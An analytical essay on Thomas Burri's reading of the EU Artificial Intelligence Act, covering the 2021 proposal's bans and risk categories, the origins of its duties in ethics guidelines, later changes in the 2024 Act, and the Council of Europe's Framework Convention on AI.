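# Thomas Burri's analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

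## Burri, the 2021 proposal and its risk categories

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans a few uses of AI, permits others only under detailed duties, and leaves most AI alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented a draft (the proposal) on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, amended it and adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the Act). An EU regulation binds people and companies directly, without national laws to carry it out. Many articles changed number and wording between 2021 and 2024, so a comment on the proposal may not apply to the Act.

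Thomas Burri is a professor of international and European law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. He joined as an assistant professor in 2011 and became a full professor on 1 August 2026, according to the university's *Appointment* (2026). Much of his work concerns international courts, but he took up robots and machine learning early. In 2016 he published an article on the politics of robot autonomy and had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He has also organised a competition, with 100,000 Swiss francs in prize money, to test whether the EU's AI legislation is workable.

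Burri discussed the proposal in two texts. In the first, *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021, "the primer"), he and Fredrik von Bothmer explained it in seven pages. Von Bothmer, a lawyer with a doctorate from St. Gallen, was then a human rights manager at the carmaker Daimler and wrote in a personal capacity. They dated the primer 21 April 2021, the day of the proposal, and posted it online a day later. It is a first reading of a draft that they expected the Council and Parliament to change substantially. Burri wrote the second text alone, as a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) titled *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter covers the same categories more briefly and adds the thesis that the duties originated in ethics guidelines, which were turning into binding domestic law while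 international law remained passive.

### From a robotics resolution to a draft law

In Burri's account, the EU's path to AI legislation began with robotics. A 2016 draft report in the European Parliament contained a rudimentary code of ethics for robotics researchers, but AI was not yet a priority. Burri found an "alarmist undertone" in the report. Parliament adopted it as a resolution in 2017, which put pressure on the Commission to legislate. In 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy, and one of its three aims was an appropriate legal and ethical framework. The Commission then appointed a group of experts, who delivered guidelines for "trustworthy" AI in 2019.

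The next step was a White Paper, a document in which the European Commission sets out policy options before it drafts a law. Burri's chapter dates it to 2019, but the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives the date as 19 February 2020, which fits better with Burri's own remark that the proposal followed a year later. The White Paper made two choices that shaped what followed. It preferred a single law for all kinds of AI to a series of amendments for individual sectors, and it tied the strictness of regulation to the level of risk.

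A public consultation on the White Paper ran until June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals and 352 from businesses and their associations. Ursula von der Leyen had already promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications of AI" before she became president of the European Commission in 2019. In October 2020 the European Council, which brings together heads of state and government, called for measures against opacity and bias, and Parliament sent the Commission its own draft regulation on ethical principles. The Commission said it had taken Parliament's text into account.

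### The four bans

Burri and von Bothmer divide the proposal's subject matter into three categories: uses of AI that it bans, high-risk AI that it regulates in detail, and low-risk AI that it addresses to a limited extent.

Article 5 of the proposal banned four uses of AI. The first two were materially distorting a person's behaviour through subliminal techniques and doing so by exploiting the vulnerability of a group, such as children or disabled people. The third was social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of people by their conduct or character. The fourth was real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces in a live camera feed against a watch list. The ban on biometric identification covered only law enforcement.

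The first two bans applied only if a practice distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. A hidden cue that moves a shopper from one brand of soap to another would distort behaviour but still be lawful. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification did not require such harm.

Burri and von Bothmer also stress that the bans were limited to the use of AI and left its development free. They call this essential because AI is general-purpose, and a technique that someone could abuse usually has innocent uses too. "Use" is slightly too narrow, since the first three bans in the proposal also covered placing such a system on the market or putting it into service. A company would still have been allowed to develop a manipulative system, but not to sell it.

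Burri and his co-author mainly criticize the first two bans for being vague. The key terms were not standard legal terms, and no court had interpreted them. The bans seemed to require some ill intent, perhaps fraudulent or deceptive, but did not state this explicitly. If courts read "psychological harm" widely, the bans might cover social media bots that pose as ordinary users to influence voters, and the two authors doubt that this was necessary. A voter who changes their mind because of a bot has not suffered psychological harm in any ordinary sense, so the example depends heavily on that wide reading. The proposal also contained a milder remedy, a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Still, the uncertainty could have been expensive, since breaching a ban carried a fine of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

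The ban on live biometric identification was clearer but had exceptions. Police could use the technology to search for crime victims, to avert a concrete threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain crimes. Each use had to be necessary and proportionate, and an independent authority had to approve it. Burri and von Bothmer read the list of grounds as exhaustive. They thought the exception was suitably tight, if one wants any exception at all.

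### Two routes to high risk

An AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first was through product safety law. Annex II of the proposal listed existing EU legislation on toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, machinery and other goods. AI counted as high-risk if it was such a product, or a part of one, and the listed legislation required an outside body to check the product before sale. AI in a toy that needed no outside check was therefore not high-risk by this route.

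The second route to high-risk classification was Annex III, which listed areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Within each area the annex named particular uses, and a system was high-risk if it was intended for one of them.

Under the 2021 proposal, a program sold to a police force to estimate how likely named individuals are to reoffend would be high-risk, however simple its statistics. Annex II would not apply, because the program is not a lift or a medical device, but Annex III covers law enforcement and lists the prediction of reoffending among the uses in that area. The same method would fall outside Annex III if it were sold to a telephone operator to predict which customers will cancel their contracts.

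The company could still have sold the system if it was classified as high-risk, but as the "provider" it would have had to meet duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, and then certify its own compliance. Only some biometric systems on the Annex III list needed an outside assessor. The police force, as the "user", would have had to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Criminal procedure belongs largely to the member states, and it was unclear to Burri and von Bothmer whether the EU had the power to regulate predictive policing at all.

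They describe the two annexes as legally exhaustive. The Commission could add new uses, but only within the areas Annex III already named. They think this should have prevented the EU's Court of Justice from extending the category by interpretation, but they note that the Court has treated some annexes flexibly.

### Did most AI have to carry a flag?

The primer is misleading on the third category. Burri and von Bothmer write that the vast majority of existing algorithms belong in it, and that the proposal "essentially requires AI to be flagged". Burri repeats the idea in the chapter, where he says most AI is subject to a duty of "some degree of transparency".

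Article 52 of the proposal covered only "certain AI systems", which Article 1 listed as systems that interact with people, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features, and systems that generate or manipulate images, sound or video. A chatbot, for example, had to be recognisable as a machine. Spam filters and programs that forecast electricity demand do not interact with people in this sense.

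The Commission's own scheme had four levels, which Euronews (2021) described as a pyramid. The "limited risk" level carried transparency duties. Below it was "minimal risk", which covered systems such as spam filters and AI in video games. According to the Commission's announcement, as published by EUbusiness, the vast majority of AI systems fall into this lowest level, where the draft "does not intervene". Burri's third category merges these two levels and applies the transparency duties for "limited risk" to both.

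The mistake has an understandable source in the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, which said that "only very limited transparency obligations" applied to non-high-risk AI and gave flagging as an example. A quick reader could take that as a rule for all AI outside the high-risk category. The primer lists the duties of Article 52 correctly a few pages later, so the error lies in the summary. It still matters, because it suggests that the proposal placed obligations on nearly all AI, when most developers would have had none.

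### What the Act changed

The four levels survived the negotiations, but Parliament and the Council moved systems between them and added rules that fit none of them.

The final Act bans more practices than the 2021 proposal did. It partly bans predictive policing, which the proposal classed as high-risk. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation that had campaigned for a full ban since 2021, reported in *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* that the ban covers some predictions about individuals but not systems that forecast crime by area. Under Article 5, the company in the example above may not sell its program if the predictions rest solely on profiling or personality traits. If they also rest on other evidence, the program remains high-risk. The Act also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

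Parliament and the Council also rewrote the ban on manipulation. It now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, which makes explicit some of the intent that Burri and von Bothmer had to infer. The harm must now be "significant", but it no longer has to be physical or psychological. The terms are still debatable, and so is whether they cover the election bot.

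The rules on emotion recognition changed most between the proposal and the Act. The proposal required only a notice for consumer devices that infer their wearer's feelings. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Draft Commission guidance classifies smartwatches that infer feelings from data such as heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. The high-risk list now also includes systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data, under the biometrics entry in SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024).

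The Act keeps both routes to high-risk status, although the product list is now Annex I. It also adds an exception to the second route, under which the proposal had treated every listed use as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can show that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A tool that finds duplicate job applications could qualify. The provider must document its reasoning, and a system that profiles people can never qualify.

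The largest addition concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. These models have no particular intended use, so they don't fit easily into categories based on intended use, and the Act gives them separate rules. It classes some of them as posing "systemic risk" and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attack. Parliament and the Council treated the general-purpose character of AI as a reason to regulate the model itself, whereas Burri and von Bothmer had seen it as a reason to regulate uses and leave development free.

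### Is the Act really based on risk?

Burri took the risk-based structure largely as given. Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach but that the EU carried it out badly. Ebers is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and president of the Robotics & AI Law Society. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the paper.

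He first argues that a regulator who weighs risk properly must ask what society loses by going without a technology. EU law on medical devices does this by letting a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. An opaque neural network that diagnoses more accurately than a transparent program could pass that test. Ebers finds no equivalent in the Act, so it is unclear whether the network's opacity is acceptable there.

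Ebers also questions the evidence behind the risk categories. The Commission never explained how it chose the areas in Annex III, relied heavily on consultations, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk uses with little justification. Ebers concludes that the categories reflect a political compromise and are largely arbitrary. Because the lists are fixed in advance, they also cover too much in some places and too little in others. Harmless tools in a listed area start out as high-risk, while military AI and self-driving cars lie outside the main rules. He considers the computing threshold for general-purpose models arbitrary too, since smaller models can be just as risky.

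Some of these criticisms can be answered. The gaps for weapons and vehicles are little evidence of how lawmakers ranked the risks. Burri and von Bothmer point out that the EU has no power to regulate military matters, and the European Commission intended to include the high-risk requirements in the separate legislation on cars and aircraft. Fixed lists also let a company check Annex III before it builds anything, whereas a case-by-case assessment would leave it uncertain until a regulator or a court had decided. Article 6(3) now allows exceptions for minor tools. Ebers still objects that the provider bears the burden of proof, but this is a fairly modest objection because the provider knows the system best.

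The Act improves on the proposal by requiring the Commission to consider a system's likely benefits when it adds a use to Annex III. Article 7 of the proposal did not include benefits in its list of factors. Ebers wants benefits to count as a separate test rather than one factor among many. But this conflicts with his argument that violations of fundamental rights cannot be placed on a scale from trivial to serious. If the harm of a wrongful police suspicion cannot be measured, it cannot easily be weighed against efficiency gains. In that case, a list drawn up by elected legislators is a defensible way to settle the matter.

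His criticism of the evidence and one of his examples are harder to dismiss. Health software that does not legally count as a medical device can still affect patients, but it falls under no listed product law and mostly outside the areas in Annex III. Ebers believes that the Commission can repair most of the Act's defects through guidelines and amendments to the annex. The Commission cannot repair this defect by itself, because it can still add high-risk uses only within the areas already listed.

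## How ethics guidelines became binding duties

The risk categories determine who has duties under the Act. Burri's main thesis in the chapter is that these duties came about through what he calls norm diffusion. People and organisations without lawmaking power write norms, the norms spread across borders, and legislatures make them binding in domestic law, which for him includes EU law. In the conventional picture of international law, states instead agree on a rule in a treaty, or form it through custom, and then apply it at home. Burri calls norm diffusion "bottom to bottom" because it can happen without any agreement between states. He does not think that most law arises this way, and he admits that the process is hard to trace.

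### From principles to legislation

Engineers and researchers wrote the first principles. A British group drew up rules for robotics in 2010. The IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers, began work on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015 and published a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and a full edition in 2019. Burri discloses that he co-wrote its section on law, so he has some stake in the document's influence, although he traces the EU's duties mainly to its general principles rather than to his own section.

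Two shorter documents appeared in 2017. A group of AI professionals drew up the Asilomar principles, which cover topics from research funding to self-improving AI. The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (USACM) issued principles on algorithms, including awareness of bias, explanations and records for audits. In 2018, the University of Montreal published the Montreal Declaration, which contains ten broad and largely aspirational principles. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now put together the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning, which sets out firm duties for states and weaker ones for companies. Google and IBM also adopted their own principles that year, but no outsider verified that they kept to them.

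France, Germany and China then included ethics in their national AI strategies, while the American strategy largely left it out. A committee of the British House of Lords proposed five principles in 2018, along with an AI code that could later serve as a basis for legislation.

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. They contain four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements for putting them into practice. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, two-thirds of the expert group's members were from industry, and members described industry pressure to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the group's policy recommendations. Two years after the guidelines, the Commission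 proposed the AI Act. Burri regards the proposal as apparently the first formal step anywhere towards binding domestic legislation on AI.

### The data rules, from principle to law

Burri groups the duties for high-risk AI under data, transparency, technical reliability, and procedure. The data rules in Article 10 of the proposal are his best example of ethics guidelines diffusing into law.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and was trained on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions. If the employer mostly hired men, the program may learn to rank women lower. Several of the ethics documents covered this problem. USACM's first principle was that designers and users should be aware of possible bias and the harm it can cause, and another recommended describing where the data came from. Under the Montreal Declaration, AI must not "create, reinforce, or reproduce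 discrimination". Google committed itself to avoiding bias, and IBM advised developers to monitor their training data and to "test early and often". Other documents left the subject out, and Burri notes that the Asilomar principles did not address bias explicitly.

A developer who had read all of these would have known the aim but had to work out most of the checks alone. Article 10 of the proposal turned the aim into a list of tasks. The provider had to examine how it collected and prepared the data, whether it had enough suitable data, what gaps there were, and whether the data might be biased. It also had to state its assumptions about what the data measured. That last task matters a great deal for the hiring program, because past decisions show whom managers preferred, which may not be who would have done the job best.

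The proposal also required the data themselves to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, and to suit the people and setting the system was meant for. A training set with hardly any women would have failed this test. Burri acknowledges that the ethics documents generally covered data governance in less depth and went straight to avoiding bias.

The law could also make exceptions to other laws, which no declaration can do. To find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of such information. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, Article 10(5) of the proposal created an exemption for providers of high-risk AI who needed sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Under the proposal, a breach of Article 10 carried the same maximum fine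 as a breach of the bans.

### Transparency, reliability and procedure

Article 13 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk AI so that users could interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers also had to supply clear information on its capabilities, limits and the risks of foreseeable misuse. Burri links these requirements to the IEEE's principle that the basis of a decision should "always be discoverable", to USACM's call for explanations and to an Asilomar principle that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm.

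Article 13 matched these principles less closely than Burri suggests. The Montreal Declaration connects intelligible AI with democratic scrutiny, and the Asilomar principle most obviously benefits people who have been harmed. Article 13 served the "user", so in the hiring example the employer would have received the information, not the rejected applicant.

The third bundle, in Article 15, required an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to attempts to trick the system. Burri finds precedents in the IEEE's principles on effectiveness and misuse, the Montreal Declaration's principle of prudence and Google's promise to build and test AI for safety. These similarities are weak evidence that Article 15 came from the guidelines, because almost any law on technical products requires them to be safe and to work.

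Burri's fourth bundle consists of procedural duties. Providers had to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI (Article 9), write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, assess their own conformity and register the system in an EU database. Burri concedes that most of this is hard to trace to ethics documents. USACM recommended records for audits, but none of the documents called for a comprehensive risk management system. He explains this by saying that ethical norms are about substance, whereas procedural duties are about implementation.

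Burri concedes slightly too much here. The first of the seven requirements in the 2019 expert guidelines is human agency and oversight, and Google had promised to keep its AI under human direction and control. Women Leading in AI, a group he cites, proposed impact assessments for algorithms and a certificate of fairness in 2019, so some writers on AI ethics had clearly thought about implementation.

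### Binding law with soft duties

Burri's main criticism is that the duties remained soft even though an EU regulation would impose them. His chief example is Article 9 of the proposal, which required a provider to reduce its system's risks until the remaining ones were "judged acceptable" but did not specify which risks were acceptable. Suppose the hiring company finds that its program overlooks qualified women slightly more often than qualified men. It retrains the program, which narrows the gap but does not close it, and records the remaining gap as acceptable. Article 9 contained no figure that anyone could use to check that judgment. In most cases, the company would also have certified its own conformity.

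This freedom also burdens the provider, Burri points out, because a court might reject its judgment after harm has occurred. He asks whether the provider of an enormously beneficial system would escape liability if it had managed and accepted an exceptionally high risk that then came true.

Burri makes similar points about other duties. The proposal did not directly prohibit discrimination and relied on data governance and transparency to prevent it. Users had to be able to interpret the output, but the proposal gave nobody a right to explicable AI. Providers had to allow for human oversight, which is less than the "human control" that diplomats have discussed for autonomous weapons. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that users only had to follow the provider's instructions on oversight, so a careless user would not be liable if those instructions were lax. Burri concludes that the proposal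 "extends the life of ethical norms" and continues "their approach of indulgence".

In international law, "soft" usually describes norms that are not binding. The duties in the proposal were binding and backed by fines and supervisory authorities, so they were soft only in that they left a lot to the provider's discretion. The missing ban on discrimination is also less serious than it sounds, because other EU law already prohibits discrimination. The rejected applicant's difficulty is proving it, and the records that Article 10 requires could help an authority investigate. But the objection to Article 9 holds, because a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level means little until someone other than the provider decides what is acceptable.

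### Did the duties really come from ethics?

Similar wording does not prove that one text was based on another. Bias, opacity and vulnerability to manipulation are well-known weaknesses of machine learning, and Burri calls them the three most pressing concerns. Officials would probably have written rules about them even without reading the Montreal Declaration. Burri also describes diffusion as gradual and multidirectional, with "plenty of back and forth", which may well be accurate but makes his thesis hard to refute.

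The evidence is better for the last step, from the expert guidelines to the proposal. The Commission's explanatory memorandum described the requirements for high-risk AI as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" of the expert group, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency are among the group's seven requirements and also appear in the titles of articles in the proposal. Societal and environmental well-being, another of the seven, has no counterpart among the high-risk duties.

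The earlier step, from private principles to the expert guidelines, is less certain. Burri notes that the guidelines explicitly drew on work within the EU institutions, especially a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission. This suggests a shorter history, in which the Commission asked for ethical advice and then based legislation on it. The IEEE, Google and the campaigners may have influenced that advice, but Burri shows only that they had published similar ideas.

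The final Act acknowledges the guidelines in its recitals, which explain the law but create no duties. *Recital 7*, in the European Commission's online edition, says the common rules for high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Parliament and the Council thus treated the guidelines as a source for the duties and also kept them as separate, voluntary principles. This fits partial absorption of ethics into law better than complete conversion. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha emphasizes that other regulators mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules "instead". That is compatible with partial absorption, because the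 EU could reject the legal form of the guidelines and still adopt much of their content.

### The rival explanation from product safety

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that much of the proposal's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision that set out a common framework for product legislation, although the proposal may look new. That framework continues a technique long known as the "New Approach". The legislature sets essential requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its own product, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it throughout the EU. Authorities mostly step in once the product is on the market.

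This explains the Act's procedural duties, which Burri found had few roots in ethics guidelines. Quality management, technical files and self-assessment are routine for manufacturers of machinery or toys. More than a million companies worldwide are certified under ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard.

Providers' freedom more likely comes from product law than from the indulgent character of ethics, to which Burri attributes it. The 2008 decision already justified self-assessment because the manufacturer knows the design and is therefore "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure". Toy makers had this kind of freedom long before anyone wrote principles for AI.

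The product-safety explanation has limits as well. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, product-safety laws normally impose the same requirements on all the products they cover and vary only the strictness of the checks. The proposed AI Act varied the duties according to risk. Burri doesn't derive this feature from ethics either, since he says the risk-based approach was largely absent from the ethics documents. Product-safety law also doesn't explain why a law about technical conformity should deal with bias and fundamental rights, a combination that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call novel.

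The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Many of the topics the duties cover came from the expert guidelines, while the procedures and much of the discretion came from product law. Norm diffusion therefore explains the duties' topics better than how they work.

### How the duties changed in the Act

Parliament and the Council softened the standard for data. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the proposal's standard was less strict than it seemed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out that a recital required only that data be "sufficiently" good for the system's purpose. Real datasets are rarely free of errors, so the proposed rule, read literally, would have been nearly impossible to follow.

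The proposal required providers to examine their data for possible bias, and the Act also requires them to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, extended the permission to use sensitive data for this purpose. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk AI, as well as providers and users of other AI, where such processing is strictly necessary. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised the original permission for leaving out providers of AI that is not high-risk.

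Article 9 of the Act still requires only that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", so Burri's central objection stands. The Act also leaves most conformity assessment to providers. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an assessment of the compromise text, describes the omission of compulsory audits by independent third parties as regrettable.

The Act also places a new procedural duty on "deployers", whom the proposal called "users". Article 27 requires some of them to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Parliament had wanted a broad duty, but the negotiators limited it to public bodies, private operators of public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions. A private employer that uses AI for hiring would normally be exempt. According to Verfassungsblog, the negotiators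 also dropped the duty to involve representatives of the people affected, and deployers only need to plan measures to take if a risk materialises.

The right to explanation in Article 86 responds more substantially to Burri's criticism. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation. The deployer must explain the role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The rejected applicant could therefore learn that the employer relied on a low ranking. It is less clear whether the employer must also explain why the program ranked her low, and an opaque model might make that impossible. Article 86 gives people a right to have a decision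 explained, which is still less than the right to explicable AI that Burri found lacking.

Technical standards could settle some of what the articles leave open. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, the law presumes its system meets the corresponding requirements. Providers may interpret the law for themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected them to prefer the standards, which are cheaper and safer to follow. They concluded that standardisation is "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. They worried that consumer groups lack the resources to take part and that the European Parliament has no binding veto. Verfassungsblog adds that technical bodies are poorly qualified to decide questions of value, such as how much bias is tolerable.

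So far the standards bodies have decided little. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Burri considers the duties soft. Both can be right, since a provider may have to produce a great deal of documentation without having to reach any particular result. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The company with the hiring program can use it to organise its procedures, but it has no harmonised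 standard yet for its data or for an acceptable level of bias.

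## Why international law came late

The expert guidelines and EU product law both took shape without an international treaty on AI. In Burri's "bottom to bottom" process, international law only records the result afterwards, if it plays any part at all. On the conventional view, a treaty or custom would have come first, and domestic law would have followed.

Burri limits this account to fields like AI, where private actors are free to shape the rules. He also denies that anyone pushed states out on purpose. Companies and researchers needed guidance, and international law is "notoriously slow to deliver it". States tend to notice too late that their own values are at stake.

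### What international bodies had produced by 2021

Burri's evidence is a survey of what international organisations had published on AI by 2021, all of it soft law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles in May 2019. Burri finds them highly abstract and objects that they dealt with opacity and robustness but touched on bias only through general references to values and fairness. A United Nations panel reported the same year, but on digital technology as a whole, so its recommendations were too general to be much use for AI. UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, was still discussing a draft when Burri wrote. Its members adopted the text on 24 November 2021, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk* (2022), a report by the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA).

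The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, was quicker. In April 2020 its Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on algorithmic systems, which discussed AI in depth and already distinguished high-risk from low-risk systems. Burri credits it with adding detail to the ethical norms. He also thinks worldwide instruments could eventually spread such norms to the global south and make them less Western.

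Meanwhile, many international lawyers were busy with weapons. States had been meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Burri writes that seven years of talks had yielded little except publicity. The delegates concentrated on physical weapons, such as a drone that selects its own targets, and left out cyberweapons. In his view, this kept lawyers focused on one exotic use of AI while the technology advanced much more broadly. According to EDA, the weapons debate did produce the phrase "human in the loop", which people now also use for civilian AI.

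The dates support only part of Burri's claim. The OECD adopted its principles six weeks after the EU's expert group published its guidelines, but almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The Council of Europe's recommendation also came a year before the proposal. International soft law therefore followed the first ethics documents but preceded binding legislation. It also influenced the Act. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) recounts that the Commission wrote its own definition of AI for the proposal, but the final Act went back to one close to the OECD's.

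In 2021, international law had no binding treaty on AI. Human rights treaties already applied, including their bans on discrimination, but they mainly bind states and gave little direct guidance to a company selling a hiring program.

### Why a treaty would be hard to reach

Burri also predicted that by the time states attempted a binding treaty, legislatures would have locked in their own rules, making a substantial treaty hard to reach. He leaves implicit that a government that has just passed a detailed law has good reason to resist treaty duties that conflict with it. States could then agree only on what ethics documents and domestic laws already contained. This would reduce the treaty's "compliance pull", the force with which a rule leads states to follow it, because most would already be following its content.

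If another country proposed a treaty requiring independent audits of all high-risk AI, the EU would have to oppose the clause or change its law, which lets most providers certify their own systems. Opposing the clause would be easier. The negotiators might then settle on a duty to ensure "appropriate" checks, which self-certification could satisfy.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, which infers that a treaty has little influence if it restates a consensus. A treaty that restates European law would require nothing new of the EU but might require a great deal of a country without AI legislation. Burri partly accepts this, since he expects international instruments to spread norms and make them more durable. The argument works best for states that legislated before the treaty.

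### The Framework Convention as a test

On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention, a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

States began working on a treaty before the EU had finished the Act. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for a binding instrument in October 2020, six months before the EU proposed the Act, and negotiators completed the Framework Convention and the Act within days of each other in March 2024. The process was fairly traditional. Presno Linera and Meuwese report that the Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Sixty-eight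 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, but the states first discussed drafts behind closed doors. Critics complained that this excluded campaigners, and the Council of Europe replied that it followed existing practice.

The EU set out to protect its own legislation. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, two legal scholars who wrote shortly before the text was final, explain that the Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022. The draft instructions called for a risk-based treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave technical standards an important role. The EU built the Act on product safety law partly because it has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights. Almada and Radu worried that a treaty on the same model could spread the Act's weaknesses to countries without those limits.

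One change to the draft shows the lock-in that Burri described. An early version would have required every party to be able to ban harmful AI systems. EU member states could hardly have complied, because the Act sets which AI practices are illegal in all of them. The final text requires parties only to assess whether they need a ban or a moratorium. The Act was still a proposal during most of the negotiations, so lock-in can evidently begin before a law is passed.

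Article 27 of the Framework Convention also lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves, provided they respect the treaty's object and purpose. The EU decided to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the Act and other EU law. Eunews quoted Ursula von der Leyen as saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global" when the EU signed the treaty.

The treaty still differs considerably from the Act. It has 36 articles, against the Act's 113 articles and 13 annexes, and imposes duties on states rather than companies. Its principles, such as equality, transparency and accountability, are not limited to high-risk AI. It has no fixed list of high-risk uses and requires parties to ensure that risks are assessed in context, taking account of their severity and probability and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. Presno Linera and Meuwese consider this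 a "truer" form of risk-based regulation than the Act's, and Ebers also found it missing from the Act. Presno Linera and Meuwese add that the European Court of Human Rights will probably use the treaty when it interprets human rights law.

The treaty is weaker on private companies. Each party may apply the principles to companies directly or address the risks from companies in some other way. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the Act. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's program could therefore have quite different protection in two countries that are both parties to the treaty.

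By 23 October 2026, the Framework Convention had 21 signatories: fifteen members of the Council of Europe, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. No African state had signed, and Uruguay was the only Latin American signatory.

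Burri's prediction holds up well for the EU, which made sure the treaty would require little beyond EU law. The slow ratification is weaker evidence, because treaties often take years to enter into force and this one had been open for signature for only two.

### Is Switzerland a counterexample?

Switzerland is a member of the Council of Europe but not of the EU, and it had no general AI law to defend. According to the law firm Wenger Vieli's *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, the government chose to implement the Framework Convention rather than adopt a cross-sector law modelled on the Act. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. The new rules will mainly concern public bodies, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* from the Bern University of Applied Sciences. The government plans to amend laws sector by sector and to limit general rules to areas central to fundamental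 rights, such as data protection.

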